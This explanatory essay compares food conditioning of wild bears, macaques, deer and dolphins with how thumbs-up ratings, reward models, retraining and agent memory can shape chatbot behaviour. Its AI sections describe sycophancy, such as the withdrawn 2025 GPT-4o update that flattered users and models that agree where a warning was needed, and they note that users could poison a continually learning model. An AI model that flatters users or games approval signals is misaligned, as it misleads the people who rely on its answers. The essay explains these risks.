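# How casual user rewards can condition unwanted AI behaviour

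## What food conditioning is, and how user reactions reach an AI model

Food conditioning occurs when a wild animal learns to associate people or their property with food and begins to seek them out. The best-known cases involve bears. AI chatbots can pick up habits in a way that looks similar. A developer records how ordinary users react to a chatbot's answers, and some of those reactions shape later answers. The people who supply the rewards, such as a hiker who leaves a sandwich on a rock or a user who clicks thumbs-up on an answer that felt nice, mostly don't intend to teach these habits.

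In September 2026, staff at Grand Teton National Park in Wyoming killed a black bear at Delta Lake, in the backcountry. According to ABC News' *Bear euthanized in Grand Teton after being food-conditioned by visitors* (2026), visitors had repeatedly left food behind. The bear had eaten human food several times, kept approaching people, and had become unusually hard to scare away. The park blamed the visitors and wrote that a bear that gets food this way "can learn that approaching people pays off". In AI, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings supplied part of the reward used to train an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update in April 2025 and withdrew it within days because it flattered users so heavily, though the users who clicked thumbs-up were presumably not asking for flattery.

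Small rewards from unconnected people can ruin a bear. Can they also teach an AI system behaviour that nobody wants, and if so, does the remedy have to be as drastic as the one at Delta Lake? The analogy might break down because a chatbot, unlike a bear, usually doesn't learn from a reward on the spot.

### Food conditioning and habituation

People often say that a fed bear has "lost its fear", which conflates two kinds of learning, food conditioning and habituation. *A proposed lexicon of terms and concepts for human–bear management* (Hopkins, Herrero and colleagues, 2010) proposes a separate definition for each. A food-conditioned bear has learned to associate people, human activities, places that people use, or food containers with food of human origin. A habituated bear shows little or no visible reaction to people because it has repeatedly encountered them, or traces of them, without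 substantial consequence. Habituation requires no food and leaves a bear indifferent to people, whereas food conditioning draws it towards them.

Food conditioning and habituation can occur separately. In Yellowstone and Great Smoky Mountains national parks, some bears enter empty campsites at night, dig through the fire rings for scraps and leave before anyone sees them. Hopkins and colleagues count these bears as food-conditioned but not habituated, because they want the food but still avoid people. Other bears, in the Rocky Mountain parks, graze on roadside plants and ignore the traffic and onlookers. They are habituated, but human food isn't involved. In practice, each tends to lead to the other. Handouts bring a bear close to people often enough that it gets used to them, and a bear that is used to people spends its time near human food.

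That may be why the words get mixed up so often. Oregon Department of Fish and Wildlife's *Wildlife officials lethally remove habituated bear near Henry Hagg Lake* (2019) describes a bear that biologists found eating trail mix, sunflower seeds and cracked corn beside a road, so "food-conditioned" would have been the better word. *Changing the narrative on human–bear conflicts by standardizing bear management terms* (Lackey, Telesco and colleagues, 2025) cites a California press release about a "severely food-habituated bear". Hopkins and colleagues had already called "food-habituated" self-contradictory, because a bear that seeks out human food has not become indifferent to it.

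Lackey and colleagues also tightened the definition of a food-conditioned bear to one that has learned the association by getting human food repeatedly, without substantial consequence. The Get Bear Smart Society, an advocacy group, says in *What is Food Conditioning?* that a single success may be enough. Both can be true if one success starts the habit and the definition describes the bear that managers meet some months later. Food conditioning also comes in degrees. Hopkins and colleagues describe one bear that patrols campgrounds from spring to autumn, eats there daily and keeps coming back however often staff chase it off. They contrast it with a bear that scavenges a few empty campsites at night in a season when wild food is scarce.

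The distinction matters for working out what caused a behaviour. In August 2025 a brown bear killed a hiker on Mount Rausu in northern Japan, and rumours spread that people had been feeding it. The official inquiry by the regional bear-management council, 知床ヒグマ対策連絡会議's *2025年羅臼岳登山道ヒグマ人身事故 報告書* (2026), found no confirmed feeding. The bear was an eleven-year-old mother with two cubs. Visitors had reported what was probably the same family more than thirty times that year, and staff had repeatedly driven her off because she did not avoid people. The inquiry concluded that she had likely attacked in defence after a sudden meeting on a narrow, blind bend, though it could not rule out a deliberate attack. She was thoroughly used to people, but there is no evidence that anyone had rewarded her. Similarly, a chatbot that flatters its users has not necessarily learned to do so from them.

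A single sighting of a bear eating human food is not enough to diagnose food conditioning, because the bear may not rely on that food. In *Black Bear Behavior and Movements Are Not Definitive Measures of Anthropogenic Food Use*, Hardeman, Vander Zanden and colleagues (2023) measured forms of carbon and nitrogen in the hair of Florida bears. Hair reflects diet over the months in which it grows, and food made with corn or cane sugar raises its level of carbon-13. Witnesses had seen 28 of the bears eating human food, but six of those 28 lacked the dietary signature of relying on it, as did 22 of all 55 bears from in or near developed areas. The method measures what a bear ate, not what it learned, so a bear that raids bins every night but rarely gets food would appear unconditioned.

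### Reinforcement, in bears and in language models

Reinforcement happens when the consequence of an action makes that action more likely in similar situations. If a bear smells garbage, pushes over the can and eats what falls out, it is more likely to push over the next can it sees, perhaps even one with no smell. An unpleasant consequence makes the action less likely, and if the food stops coming, the habit tends to fade, which psychologists call extinction. All of this can happen without the can's owner intending anything or the bear understanding anything about the owner.

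A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, has no experiences of this sort to learn from once it is in service. It produces text one small piece at a time, by calculating how probable each possible next piece is. The calculation runs through a network of units joined by a vast number of connections, each with a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit influences another. Teaching a model anything lasting means changing these weights. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article from the AI news outlet Transformer, explains that the weights start out random and that training adjusts them until the network does something useful.

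Most of that training consists of predicting existing text. Developers then usually add a stage of reinforcement learning. The model writes an answer, some procedure gives the answer a score, and the training program changes the weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable. The score is the reward signal: the number that training tries to raise. In its simplest form the rule is

change in weights = step size × (reward − average reward) × direction

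where "direction" is the adjustment that would make this particular answer more probable. An answer that scores above average becomes more likely, and one that scores below average becomes less likely. The word "reward" can mislead here. The model does not get anything in the way a bear gets a sandwich. A number enters a calculation, and the calculation alters other numbers.

Where does the score come from? People cannot grade millions of answers by hand, so developers often train a reward model, a second model that predicts how people would rate an answer. In the standard method, people compare two answers to the same request and pick the one they prefer. The reward model learns to give each answer a score r such that

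probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If the reward model gives two answers equal scores, it predicts that people will choose each one half the time. If answer A scores one point higher, it predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. Suppose people pick the more flattering of two otherwise equally good answers 55% of the time. The reward model then learns to score the flattering answer about 0.2 points higher, and in later training it gives similar flattering drafts the same advantage without anyone reviewing them. It learns from which answer people picked, and the comparisons don't record whether that answer left them better off. Developers commonly subtract a penalty from the reward when the AI model drifts too far from its starting point, which limits how strongly training favours flattery but doesn't stop training from favouring it.

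### Four routes from a reaction to later behaviour

Pressing thumbs-up does not by itself change a deployed model. Developers normally train a model before release and then freeze its weights, so telling a chatbot that it did a good job, as Transformer points out, has no effect on them. Praise typed into the chat can still influence the next few answers, because the model reads the conversation each time it replies. A click leaves a record in a company's database. Whether that record ever affects a model's behaviour depends on how the developer has set up the product, and there are four main ways it can.

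The best-known way user reactions reach a model is through training. The developer collects thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, or less deliberate signs such as an annoyed follow-up message, and uses them to train a reward model or directly as a reward signal for the next version. This affects everyone who uses that version, including people who have never rated anything. Training and releasing a model typically takes weeks or months, so the effect is delayed. Any one person's click is a tiny part of the total.

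Usage data can also decide which version of a model the public gets. A developer with two finished candidates can run an A/B test, giving different versions to random groups of users and comparing how the groups rate the answers, for example, or how many people come back the next day. The test might take days or weeks, after which the developer releases the winner to everybody. Users' reactions in this case select between sets of weights without changing them, so the process is closer to breeding than to the conditioning of a fed bear.

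Live retraining is much more like the campsite. The developer keeps adjusting the weights while the product is in use, with users' behaviour as the reward signal, and releases the updated model every few days or even hours. The effect again reaches everyone who uses the updated model. Transformer cites social media feeds, which adjust to users' interests in real time, as a rough existing example. It says it is good that frontier chatbots do not learn from each conversation, because malicious users could easily teach such a model to be racist, and enough updates from well-meaning users would probably make it lose its original training. In the same article, the computer scientist Yejin Choi adds that safety tests a model passed before release may no longer be valid if it keeps learning afterwards.

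Agent memory is a store of notes or past cases that an AI system writes during use and reads back in later sessions, without changing the model's weights. If a note records that a user likes short answers and gets irritated by objections, the model is more likely to leave objections out after reading it. This can happen as soon as the next session. It normally affects only the user the notes are about, although a team that shares one store would share the effect. Transformer compares the arrangement to the film *Memento*, whose hero cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on himself instead. One practical advantage of notes is that a person can usually read and delete them, which nobody can do with a preference spread across billions of weights.

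Memory and retraining may become less separate. Google Research's Titans design, which Transformer also describes, keeps the main model frozen but runs a small memory module beside it that updates its own weights during use. Such a system could learn from one user within one session and keep what it learned in weights that nobody can simply read.

### Three features to test

Food conditioning is hard to manage because many people supply the rewards without coordinating, the harm comes later and often to someone else, and the behaviour is difficult to reverse. All three claims need checking, both against field evidence on animals and in AI systems.

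Many people rewarded the bear at Henry Hagg Lake without coordinating with one another. Over about a week, officers went several times to the same stretch of road, where people had left food, and some people had posted selfies with the bear. Each person may have fed it only a little. A chatbot has far more users than any bear has visitors, but their reactions affect the model's weights only after a developer gathers and averages them. Averaging could cancel a bad lesson as easily as strengthen it.

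The delay can be short or long. OPB (2024), the Oregon public broadcaster, reported on a two-year-old black bear in Cottage Grove. Police had warned a car dealership and one of its employees to stop feeding it. About a month after wildlife officials first heard of the bear, it cornered a woman trying to get into her house, and they killed it. The National Park Service's *Highly food conditioned grizzly bear euthanized* (2021) describes a grizzly in Grand Teton that officials killed after two years of food rewards and escalating conflict. In the corresponding chatbot case, a user would enjoy an agreeable answer and rate it well, and months later a stranger would get agreement when they needed a warning.

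Difficulty of reversal is the most contested of the three. Oregon officials told OPB that moving food-conditioned bears is generally not an option, because they tend to repeat the behaviour in the new place or travel back, some from up to 50 miles away. The Get Bear Smart Society calls it absurd to think that a bear that has tasted human food can never forage in the wild again, and says this belief has become a death sentence for bears that do not deserve one. Developers, unlike park rangers, can save a copy of a model's weights and go back to it, but someone has to notice the fault first, and the saved copy has to be free of it. Lackey and colleagues want agencies to stop saying "problem bear", partly because the phrase suggests that the problem will disappear with the bear. Another bear can learn the same behaviour if the garbage is still out, and a restored model can relearn its fault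 if the reward signal is unchanged.

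## Field observations of animals fed by many people

### A century of bear diets in Yosemite

Ecologist Jack Hopkins, who also led the work on bear terminology, and three co-authors estimated how much human food the food-conditioned black bears of Yosemite National Park in California ate in four periods between 1915 and 2007, an unusually long record for wild bears. They used the same chemical method as the Florida study, on bone as well as hair. The older samples came from museums and collections, where the team examined 52 skulls and ten pelts, according to Live Science's *Keeping Bears Away From Humans Works*. The newer hair came from bears captured by park staff and from barbed-wire snares. For comparison with a diet of only human food, Hopkins got samples of human hair from the Smithsonian Institution, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Yosemite bears and human food* (2014).

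In *Use of stable isotopes to estimate the dietary responses of black bears*, Hopkins, Koch and colleagues (2013) estimated that human food made up 13% of the bears' diet in 1915–1919, when bears fed at garbage dumps. In 1923 the park began deliberately feeding bears where visitors could watch, and the share for 1928–1939 was 27%. The park had closed the last of its feeding areas and open dumps by the early 1970s, but the share rose to 35%. The bears had gone to the campgrounds and hotels, where scattered leftovers apparently fed them better than the official feeding had.

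The fall came after 1999, when the park got money for bear-resistant food containers, for enforcing their use and for more staff. By 2001–2007 the share was back to 13%, even though visitor numbers had risen from several thousand a year to nearly four million. The timing fits the new programme well, but there was no similar park without the programme for comparison. The averages for the first three periods also rest on only about sixty dead bears in total, some of which people had killed as nuisances.

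Eating less human food did not mean that a bear had stopped looking for it. Hopkins, Koch and colleagues (2012), in *Stable isotopes to detect food-conditioned bears and to evaluate human-bear management*, followed nine bears that they knew to be food-conditioned. Staff recaptured these bears 14 times between 2001 and 2007, and every time the bear still counted as food-conditioned. The same study tested 145 bears of unknown status and classed only 19 of them, or 13%, as food-conditioned. (That 13% is a share of bears. The other is a share of what food-conditioned bears ate.)

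A small minority of bears probably caused most of the trouble in Yosemite. Over two decades, according to UC San Diego (2015), the park recorded more than 12,000 incidents with black bears, which injured nearly 50 people and caused $3.7 million in property damage. No bear had ever killed anyone there when Live Science reported on the diet study. Hopkins told Live Science that bears that eat human food tend to be larger and to reproduce better, but that people shoot them more often.

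### How cubs pick up the habit

Food conditioning can persist from one generation of bears to the next. *Socially learned foraging behaviour in wild black bears, Ursus americanus* (Mazur and Seher, 2008) reports on cubs studied in Sequoia and Yosemite national parks from 1995 to 2006. Food-conditioned mothers reared 79 of them. Of these, 48 grew up on human food, and 39 of the 48 (81%) continued to eat it once they were independent. The other 31 grew up in the wild, and 26 of them (84%) foraged in the wild later. Nine wild mothers reared 20 cubs, and 18 of those were still wild at the end of their second year. Where a cub grew up therefore mattered more than whether its mother was food-conditioned. This is encouraging because locking up food is easier than retraining a mother bear.

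Grizzly cubs may learn conflict behaviour from their mothers or inherit a bold temperament. *Nature vs. Nurture* (Morehouse, Graves and colleagues, 2016) tested these explanations in southwestern Alberta. Cubs spend two or three years with their mother, and their father plays no part in raising them. Conflict behaviour should therefore run in both parents' lines if it is genetic, but only in the mother's if cubs learn it. The researchers collected hair from 2011 to 2014, then used DNA to identify 213 grizzlies and work out their parentage. They called a bear a "problem bear" if it had damaged property, eaten human food, attacked livestock or pets, or come into conflict with a person.

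Five of the eight offspring of problem mothers (62.5%) were problem bears themselves, compared with about 26% of the offspring of other mothers. Problem fathers made no difference. Of their offspring, 29.6% were problem bears, compared with 28.6% of all offspring with known fathers. This pattern is what we would expect if cubs learn the behaviour from their mothers, but the result for mothers was only just statistically significant, and the 62.5% would have been 50% if one of the five had not been a problem bear.

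Breck, Williams and colleagues (2008), however, found little sign that food conditioning ran in families. Their study, *Using Genetic Relatedness to Investigate the Development of Conflict Behavior*, compared 116 black bears from Yosemite and the Lake Tahoe basin, but included only nine mother–offspring pairs. Hopkins (2013), in *Use of genetics to investigate socially learned foraging behavior*, also studied Yosemite bears and concluded that cubs mostly learn the behaviour from their mothers, while some bears learn it alone. These findings can be reconciled because, as Morehouse and colleagues point out, bears have little need to learn from others where human food is easy to find.

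*Ontogeny shapes individual dietary specialization in female European brown bears (Ursus arctos)* (2024) found that daughters can learn a diet from their mothers, but noted that no earlier study had separated the mother's influence from both genes and surroundings at once. A cub raised at a campground, for example, sees its mother raid coolers but also learns where the campground is. Mothers probably do pass the habit on, and growing up near the campground probably contributes too. Either way, food from a camper can lead bears born after that camper has left to seek human food.

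### Macaques and the price of a pair of glasses

At the Uluwatu temple in Bali, long-tailed macaques steal visitors' belongings and trade them back for food. A monkey watches a visitor, approaches, snatches something and steps aside to wait. Someone, usually a temple staff member, then offers it raw eggs, crackers or small bags of fruit until it lets go of the item. Leca, Gunst and colleagues (2021) filmed these trades on 273 days in 2015 and 2016, in a population of 333 monkeys, for *Acquisition of object-robbing and object/food-bartering behaviours*.

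People offered food to get back only 8% of stolen empty containers, such as camera bags and plastic bottles, but about 75% of hats and shoes, 91% of glasses, and 99% of phones, cameras and wallets. Subadult and adult monkeys, but not juveniles, had learned to steal the items people were more likely to trade food for. Glasses made up about a ninth of the objects within reach in a sample of visitors, but half of everything the monkeys took.

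Adult and subadult monkeys usually chose the more valuable object even when a less valuable one was just as easy to take. The researchers tested this because the monkeys had got away with glasses in 83% of attempts but with shoes in only half, so glasses may just be easier to grab. In the test, 15 monkeys were offered a tray with a hat or shoe on one side and glasses or a phone on the other. Adults chose the more valuable object in 70 of 80 trials and subadults in 68 of 80. Juveniles did so in 45 of 80, which is close to chance, and strength and reach can't explain that difference because both objects were equally easy to take.

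The older monkeys also bargained. They waited for more food when they held something valuable, and adults more often refused their least favourite food. Phones and wallets, the objects people were keenest to recover, made up only about 2% of thefts, presumably because people hold on to them tightly.

The macaques at Uluwatu have no use for glasses, but they learned which objects people value from what people would trade food to get back. Nobody set out to teach them this. When a staff member trades an egg for a stolen pair, one visitor gets their glasses back and the monkey is rewarded immediately, but the harm falls on the next visitor who wears glasses. The monkeys do not become skilled at this trade until about the age of four, and the practice has gone on for at least 30 years. Leca and colleagues describe it as unique to Uluwatu, but *Cohort dominance rank and “robbing and bartering”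 among subadult male long-tailed macaques* (2022) cites reports of it from other macaque populations in Bali.

### Deer that beg, and their fawns

Hand-feeding the fallow deer in Dublin's Phoenix Park has become common, even though the park discourages it. About 600 deer share seven square kilometres with up to ten million visitors a year. According to *SARS-CoV-2 Seropositivity in Urban Population of Wild Fallow Deer, Dublin, Ireland, 2020–2022*, the average deer group had between 12 and 22 people within 250 metres on summer weekends between 2019 and 2022. Most of the deer keep their distance, but about a quarter walk up to people and beg.

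In *Artificial selection in human-wildlife feeding interactions*, Griffin, Haigh and colleagues (2022) asked whether deer that beg have an advantage in raising young. If they do, visitors could be helping the boldest animals leave more offspring, roughly as a breeder does. Among the 134 fawns the team measured, those of begging mothers were heavier at birth. The farming news site Agriland reported that all the mothers belonged to the same herds, used the same grazing and had the same chance to meet people, which left begging as the obvious difference between them. The Dublin group later found that the beggars' fawns also grow faster and more often survive their first year.

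Begging would also have to run in families for the herd to change. Faull, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching humans for food is a behavior transmitted from mothers to offspring*, tested this with 255 fawns from 146 mothers, using nearly 12,000 observations of deer near people over six years. Fawns whose mothers begged tended to beg too. The researchers estimated the heritability of begging at 0.35 (95% interval 0.12 to 0.54), meaning that about 35% of the variation in begging was associated with shared descent. They treat this as an upper limit because their family tree contains only mothers, and a fawn spends its first months beside its mother while she begs, so some of the apparent inheritance may be learning.

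The researchers had also measured each fawn's temperament soon after birth. They weighed the fawn in a bag, then opened the bag and timed how long the fawn took to leave. Fawns that stayed in the bag for more than ten seconds, which the team interprets as boldness, were more likely to become beggars. A fawn's heart rate during handling did not predict begging.

Faull and colleagues mention that bold fawns in this herd also spend less time on the lookout and forage more efficiently, so a bold mother might have a heavier fawn at birth even if people had never fed her. They also acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether beggars are replacing the shyer deer. The evidence shows that begging is associated with better-growing fawns and runs in families. If the food causes the better growth, beggars would replace shyer deer, but so far that is a prediction. If it does happen, it will work like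 an A/B test between models, without any individual deer having to learn anything new.

The harm is also mostly a prediction. Griffin warned in 2022 that within ten years the park could have deer that consistently harass people. Later visitors would then have to deal with deer that earlier visitors had fed. University College Dublin's *Safety risk as feeding wild animals linked to artificial selection* cites Nara in Japan, where the 1,200 deer in a popular tourist park injured more than 200 people in 2019.

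### Injured dolphins in Sarasota Bay

The fed animals in the Dublin study seem to do well, but fed dolphins in Sarasota Bay, Florida, get hurt. Christiansen, McHugh and colleagues (2016), in *Food provisioning increases the risk of injury*, used records of more than 32,000 sightings of bottlenose dolphin groups between 1993 and 2014. They counted a dolphin as conditioned from the first time anyone saw it beg, take food from people, patrol around anglers, pick up their discards, or steal bait or catch. Twenty-five dolphins met that description before the study began, and 190 of the 1,142 identified dolphins did by the end.

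The rise is steep, but the count is cumulative. It includes dolphins that had since died, and a single theft of bait put an animal on the list permanently. The researchers looked more closely at 42 conditioned dolphins they had seen often, which were interacting with people in an average of just 3.5% of sightings. Over time, 18 of them interacted with people more often and 24 less often.

The injury comparison covered 404 dolphins, of which 75 had injuries from people: fishing line wrapped around the body, swallowed hooks, or wounds from boats. Conditioned dolphins were more likely to have such injuries, even after the researchers adjusted for age, since older dolphins have had more time to get hurt. About 35% of the injuries led to death or made a rescue necessary. The comparison is good evidence that feeding and injury are associated, but weaker evidence that feeding causes injury, because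 the analysis did not establish which came first and an injured dolphin might well turn to easier food. Together, conditioning and age explained only about 9% of the variation in which dolphins got hurt.

Dolphins that had spent more of the previous two years with conditioned companions were much more likely to become conditioned themselves, which suggests that they learn the habit from one another. But companions also visit the same places, and the researchers had too little data to rule out that explanation. Hunger may also have played a part. The number of conditioned dolphins began its fastest growth around 2005, when a severe red tide, a bloom of toxic algae, killed much of the bay's fish.

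Most of the people who feed the dolphins are anglers. Federal law has banned feeding wild dolphins since 1991, and a few people knowingly break it. Christiansen and colleagues attribute much of the problem to ordinary fishing. Anglers have to throw back fish that are too small, so an angler who follows the rules can end up feeding a dolphin waiting beside the boat. The dolphin bears the harm, perhaps years later and from someone else's boat or line.

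### Bold animals come to the food

None of these researchers decided which animals got fed. Animals selected themselves by approaching people, and those that do so probably differ in other ways from those that don't. Choosing at random which animals to feed would avoid this problem, but Lafferty, Trujillo and colleagues (2024), in *Bear baiting risks and mitigations*, call such experiments on bear baiting largely impractical, and unethical given the risk to bears and people. Their study relied instead on the opinions of 41 bear and wildlife experts. Of the 27 who worked outside the National Park Service, only two thought that hunters' bait made of processed food would not teach bears to associate food with people.

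One of the 27 experts reported that, in their state, bears that ate hunters' bait were no more likely to go after human food outside the hunting season. If anything, the bears that came to the bait were those already prone to conflict. This makes the question hard to settle, because someone who saw only the bait and the conflict would easily conclude that the bait had caused the conflict.

*White‐Tailed Deer Baiting Altered Black Bear Site Use but Not Movements* (Wehr, Fowler and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to an experiment. Researchers in Michigan put out corn for deer at 116 forest sites, left 81 similar sites without any, and tracked black bears with GPS collars before and after. Within three weeks, bears visited the baited sites three times as often and spent eleven times as long there. The size of their ranges and how they moved did not detectably change. Because the food clearly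 came first, the study shows that it changes where bears spend their time. But corn left on a forest floor is very different from food handed over by a hiker, and the study does not show that the bears came to connect the corn with people.

Observers can also easily misjudge which animals have been eating human food. Sightings can overstate a bear's reliance on it, as in the Florida study, or miss it. Hardeman and colleagues found the chemical signature of human food in two of 24 bears that lived almost entirely away from roads and buildings. Corn feeders that people put out for deer are one possible explanation.

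A bear that lives near people is not necessarily dangerous. In Alberta, Morehouse and colleagues detected 137 grizzlies on private land, and 82 of them had no recorded incident there. Some of those 82 may have raided a grain bin without leaving hair behind, but most bears with the opportunity still seem to have caused no incidents, so a manager who expected every bear near a farm to cause problems would be wrong more often than right.

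### Why no single feeder has reason to stop

Suppose one in every ten thousand visitors to Yosemite leaves food where a bear can get it. With four million visitors a year, that makes 400 meals. If one of those visitors reads a warning sign and takes the trouble to lock everything away, the bears still find 399, and next month's campers are in practically the same danger as before.

Feeding wild animals is what economists call a collective action problem, because everyone would be better off if everyone stopped, but hardly anyone gains by stopping alone. It is an awkward case because the feeder benefits immediately, by seeing a deer up close, getting stolen glasses back, or not having to carry a cooler to a locker. The harm comes later and falls mostly on other people or the animal. Nobody can trace a broken car window to a particular sandwich, so the person who left it never finds out. Many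 feeders don't know they are feeding anything, so appealing to their conscience won't help much.

If a single success can start the habit, the first person to feed a wild bear may do more damage than the next fifty people combined. That person can't know this, because a bear on its first visit looks much like any other bear. Each person's behaviour also matters more when there are few feeders. The car dealership employee in Oregon who kept feeding the same young bear could have made a real difference by stopping, and so could the few people in Sarasota who deliberately feed dolphins. At Monkey Mia in Western Australia, one body controls the feeding and can decide which dolphins get fish.

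Uluwatu falls somewhere in between. The staff who give the monkeys food in exchange for stolen items are a small group and could in principle agree to stop. But if only one of them refuses, a tourist goes without glasses, and the monkey can wait for a colleague who will trade. Yosemite had millions of visitors and could not count on such an agreement, so it spent its money on food containers and on staff to make people use them. Hopkins still expects a few visitors will always leave something out.

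## Trials of remedies for fed wildlife

If a few visitors will always leave food out, managers also need a way to deal with the animals that find it. They can frighten the animal, lock up the food, try to change what people do, move the animal or kill it. Few of the alternatives to killing have had a proper trial, with similar animals or neighbourhoods left alone for comparison, even though calling killing the last resort implies that the others have been tried and have failed.

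### Frightening bears away

Aversive conditioning means repeatedly treating an animal unpleasantly until it learns to avoid people or places. It aims to do more than hazing, which only drives a bear off on the spot. *Aversive conditioning increases short-term wariness but does not change habitat use* (Homstol, Raymond and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial on black bears in Whistler, a British Columbia ski resort with about 10,000 residents and 100 bears. The bears in the trial regularly went for garbage, wandered through neighbourhoods in daylight or ignored people. The researchers randomly assigned about three bears to treatment for every one left as a control.

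The team trailed each treated bear for three to five days. Whenever it misbehaved, they fired rubber bullets, bean bags, paintballs or noisy cracker shells at it, or marbles from a slingshot if no conservation officer was there with a gun. Before and after the treatment, they walked towards each bear and measured how close they could get before it left. The average distance grew from 13.6 metres to 22.7 for treated bears and shrank from 20.0 metres to 14.2 for control bears, which the team approached without shooting. Some of this change may be regression to the mean, since the groups started at different distances, but that would bring the averages closer together, and instead the treated bears went from the lower average to the higher one.

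The treated bears were warier, but the researchers found no sign that they used roads and residential areas less, by day or by night. Eight bears, four in each group, wore GPS collars that recorded their position every hour, and the researchers compared the three days before treatment with the three days after. With so few bears and days, the trial could easily have missed a real change. Homstol and colleagues also admit that the measure was crude. A bear that used to walk along a trail at noon and now slept in a thicket beside it would look unchanged.

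With each extra treatment in the previous 30 days, the odds that a bear would leave as soon as the researchers arrived rose by about 5%, so ten treatments would raise them by roughly half. The team also tested a warning signal, blowing a whistle before shooting seven of the bears, because laboratory work suggests that mammals learn faster when a distinct sound comes before the pain. These bears became no warier than the others, and may even have been less likely to run. The researchers wonder whether the whistle made them curious.

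Some of Whistler's bears were probably food-conditioned and others merely used to people. Mazur (2010), in *Does Aversive Conditioning Reduce Human–Black Bear Conflict?*, separated these cases in Sequoia National Park, California, where she tested projectiles, pepper spray and chasing on about 150 bears from 2002 to 2005. The treatment kept bears that were not yet food-conditioned from becoming so. Of the 29 that already were, 17 gave up the unwanted behaviour, six needed continual treatment, and staff killed or relocated the other six.

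Food-conditioned bears did respond worse, but more than half of them still stopped. We can't tell from this figure how many would have stopped without treatment. Treatment worked best soon after a bear had got human food, and it worked less well on yearlings than on adults. National Parks Traveler's *How Do You Scare a 300-Pound Black Bear?* (2010) gives the total as 1,050 treatments, and Newswise's *The Science of Scaring a 300-Pound Black Bear* reports that eleven bears received 90% of them, or about 86 each. Bears that staff chased this often had presumably learned that they would survive it.

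Grizzly Times' *Teaching Bears*, a review of the research on deterring bears, offers two explanations for why a bad experience with people doesn't teach a bear to avoid them in general. First, bears are good at telling situations apart, so a bear may learn to avoid one place, or even one person, and behave as before elsewhere. Second, bears have other reasons to be near people. Adult males sometimes kill cubs, and if the males keep to the backcountry, a mother may find both food and safety beside a road. A deterrent such as a rubber bullet has to outweigh these benefits. Harsher treatment may not help, because severe distress can interfere with learning.

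The review found that hazing worked better in the short term. Most hazed bears left, and they rarely returned within 24 hours. That gives managers about a day to deal with whatever attracted the bear.

### Taking the food away

Johnson, Lewis and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Ecological and Social Outcomes of a Bear-Proofing Experiment*, describe an unusually large experiment in keeping bears out of garbage in Durango, Colorado, a city of about 18,000 people. They grouped 2,269 homes into four areas and randomly assigned two to treatment and two to control. In 2013 they began giving the treatment areas free bear-resistant bins, 1,110 in all. They also visited those homes each summer to remind people to lock the bins, and left warnings where they found garbage strewn about. From 2011 to 2016, they patrolled every street and alley at dawn on garbage collection days and counted the homes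 where an animal had got into the garbage.

After the bins arrived, these incidents were 60% less common in the treatment areas than in the control areas, mostly because they had become more common in the control areas. Before the experiment, both kinds of area had five or six incidents per hundred homes each summer. Afterwards, the treatment areas had about four and the control areas about eight. The yearly total across the whole study area rose from 128 to about 139.

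Johnson and colleagues suspect that bears learned to forage where the ordinary bins were. If so, the treated streets benefited partly because bears moved to neighbouring ones. Venumière-Lefebvre and colleagues (2025), in *Bears avoid residential neighborhoods*, checked this against the movements of GPS-collared female bears from the same years. Between 2013 and 2016, the estimated probability that a bear would use the treated areas fell from about 12% to 8%, while the probability for the control areas rose only from about 11% to 12%. This suggests that the bears did not simply move to the control areas, although the evidence on the bins came from only seven bears. The avoidance grew stronger each year, as would happen if bears were gradually learning that the trip was no longer worthwhile. However, some of the change came from different bears using the area in different years.

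Whether residents secured their garbage mattered more than whether they had one of the bins. The bins had two latches that residents had to lock by hand, and on average 29% of homes in the treatment areas still left garbage accessible. Some control blocks with no free bins did better than some treated ones because people kept their garbage in the garage. A home's chance of an incident in a season was 11% on a block where 10% of homes secured their garbage, compared with 2% where 90% did. Most of the improvement came by the time about 60% of homes complied, so a town doesn't need to persuade its most careless residents. Durango later switched to bins that lock automatically, and by 2021 compliance among people using them was 92%.

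A computer simulation supports the same conclusion. In UBC Okanagan's *UBCO researchers identify best strategy to reduce human-bear conflict*, model bears moved through a landscape of vegetation, human food and people trying to scare them off. Reducing the food and scaring the bears worked best together, but if managers could do only one, reducing the food was better. These results depend on the designers' assumptions about bears, so they are weaker evidence than the garbage findings from Durango.

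*Patterns of brown bear (Ursus arctos) visits to human settlements* (Díaz-Fernández, Naves and colleagues, 2026) covers 73 records of brown bears entering villages in the Cantabrian Mountains of northern Spain between 2009 and 2021. Fruit trees were an attraction in 40 of them. In one case, a female had been going from village to village for years, and officials had hazed her repeatedly without success. The visits ended only after people removed almost all the fruit in the village.

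This is a single case rather than a trial, and the details come from an unpublished government report. Bears visited most villages in the records only once, so almost any remedy would have seemed to work there. This female is better evidence because she had kept coming back for years. Yet Díaz-Fernández and colleagues point out that Spain's official protocol for such bears contains nothing about limiting their access to food.

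### Signs, volunteers and warning notices

Keeping food from wildlife depends on people locking it up, and the usual way to get them to do that is to explain why they should. *The Carrot or the Stick?* (Baruch-Mordo, Breck and colleagues, 2011) tested this approach in Aspen, Colorado, by recording what happened to the garbage instead of asking people what they thought about bears.

The researchers first put up signs in English and Spanish at half of 68 apartment complexes and about half of 42 construction sites. The signs carried the slogan "Garbage kills bears", pictures of bears climbing in and out of dumpsters and of a mother and cub, and the address of a website, which received one visit. Violations of the garbage rules fell after the signs went up, but they also fell at the places without signs. Without that control group, the decline could have been mistaken for an effect of the signs.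 The researchers think that more people had seen a bear or suffered damage by then and had become more careful.

In the next experiment, trained volunteers went door to door in two neighbourhoods. They reached about nine in ten addresses in two weeks, but spoke to someone at only 36% of homes in one neighbourhood and 25% in the other. Afterwards, garbage was as available to bears there as in two neighbourhoods without the campaign. Residents replaced 19% of ordinary bins with bear-resistant ones and the same percentage of bear-resistant bins with ordinary ones.

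Enforcement did better, but only when it included written notices. Police began patrolling two downtown alleys every day, but for three weeks they issued almost no notices and little changed. They then agreed to tape a notice to offending dumpsters at least once a week. Dumpsters that received one were about 40% less likely to be in violation than before. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the researchers compared ticketed and unticketed dumpsters only after the planned comparison between alleys had shown no effect. Dumpsters also received notices for being left open, and some of those would have been shut the following week anyway. Still, the result fits the experience in Durango, where the team issued 121 warnings over four years and reported only nine addresses for a second offence in the same summer.

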